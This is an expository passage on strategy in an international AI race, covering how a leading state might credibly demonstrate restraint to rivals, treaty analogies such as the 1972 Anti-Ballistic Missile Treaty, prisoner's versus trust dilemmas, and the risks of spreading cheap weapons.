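To avoid being attacked while it gains power, a country leading in AI could try to show that it would not abuse its strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that this would be very difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power.

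A state can often prove its intentions by making a sacrifice that an aggressive state would refuse to make. That method fails here because an aggressive leader has even more to gain from a few quiet years than a peaceful one, and would make the sacrifice too. A public promise puts the leader's reputation at stake, but a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could do without a good reputation. Even if the present government is sincere, its successor might think differently once domination was within reach.

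Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements that take effect only if the leader breaks its word. The leader might, for example, place valuable assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked. The deposit would have to be worth more than everything the leader could gain by domination, which may be more than any country could put up. They also discuss measures that would make abuse impossible, such as AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and a foreign government could not easily check that no secret system existed.

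They argue, more hopefully, that a rival would not be certain that the leader would destroy it. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can produce overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the leader will achieve it, and a 40% chance that the leader would then use it to destroy other states. The combined chance is 10%. If the rival would risk war only when that chance exceeded 8%, the leader would need to reduce the last figure only from 40% to below 32%, which several imperfect measures together might do.

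An industrial leader, unlike a software project, can choose to leave its rival's deterrent alone. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on their missile defences so that each could still retaliate. A leader could likewise decline to put thousands of interceptors into orbit, and its rivals could check this with telescopes and radar. But if the leader later decided to build the interceptors, its automated economy might produce them in a year or two. The treaty lasted only 30 years before the United States withdrew.

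Whether any of this can work depends on what each side wants most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that advocates of racing see a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each state does best by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman see a *trust dilemma*, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome and race only because each fears the other will. Reliable inspection is enough to solve a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma the agreement must also punish cheating. The prisoner's dilemma better describes the situation of a government that values supremacy for its own sake.

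### If other states get the same weapons

A weapon cheap enough to protect a trailing great power may also be affordable for many smaller states. The leader would then have to consider how every state it wanted to coerce might react. The trailing power would also lose leverage over neighbours it had been able to bully, because they could resist it in the same way.

More owners also mean more disputes that could escalate. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and 20 would form 190. Most pairs would have no quarrel, but each new owner brings its own rivals, accidents and unreliable officers.

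Bombs would spread more slowly than pathogens, because a state without fissile material still has to produce it. A trailing power could speed the spread of both if it openly relied on a biological weapon and the leading power backed down, because other frightened governments would notice. The leading power could have the same effect by behaving as though only armed countries deserved respect.

The two rivals would therefore share an interest in keeping these weapons rare, even while each prepared to use its own. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way after nearly going to war over Cuba in 1962, when they took the lead in drafting the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.
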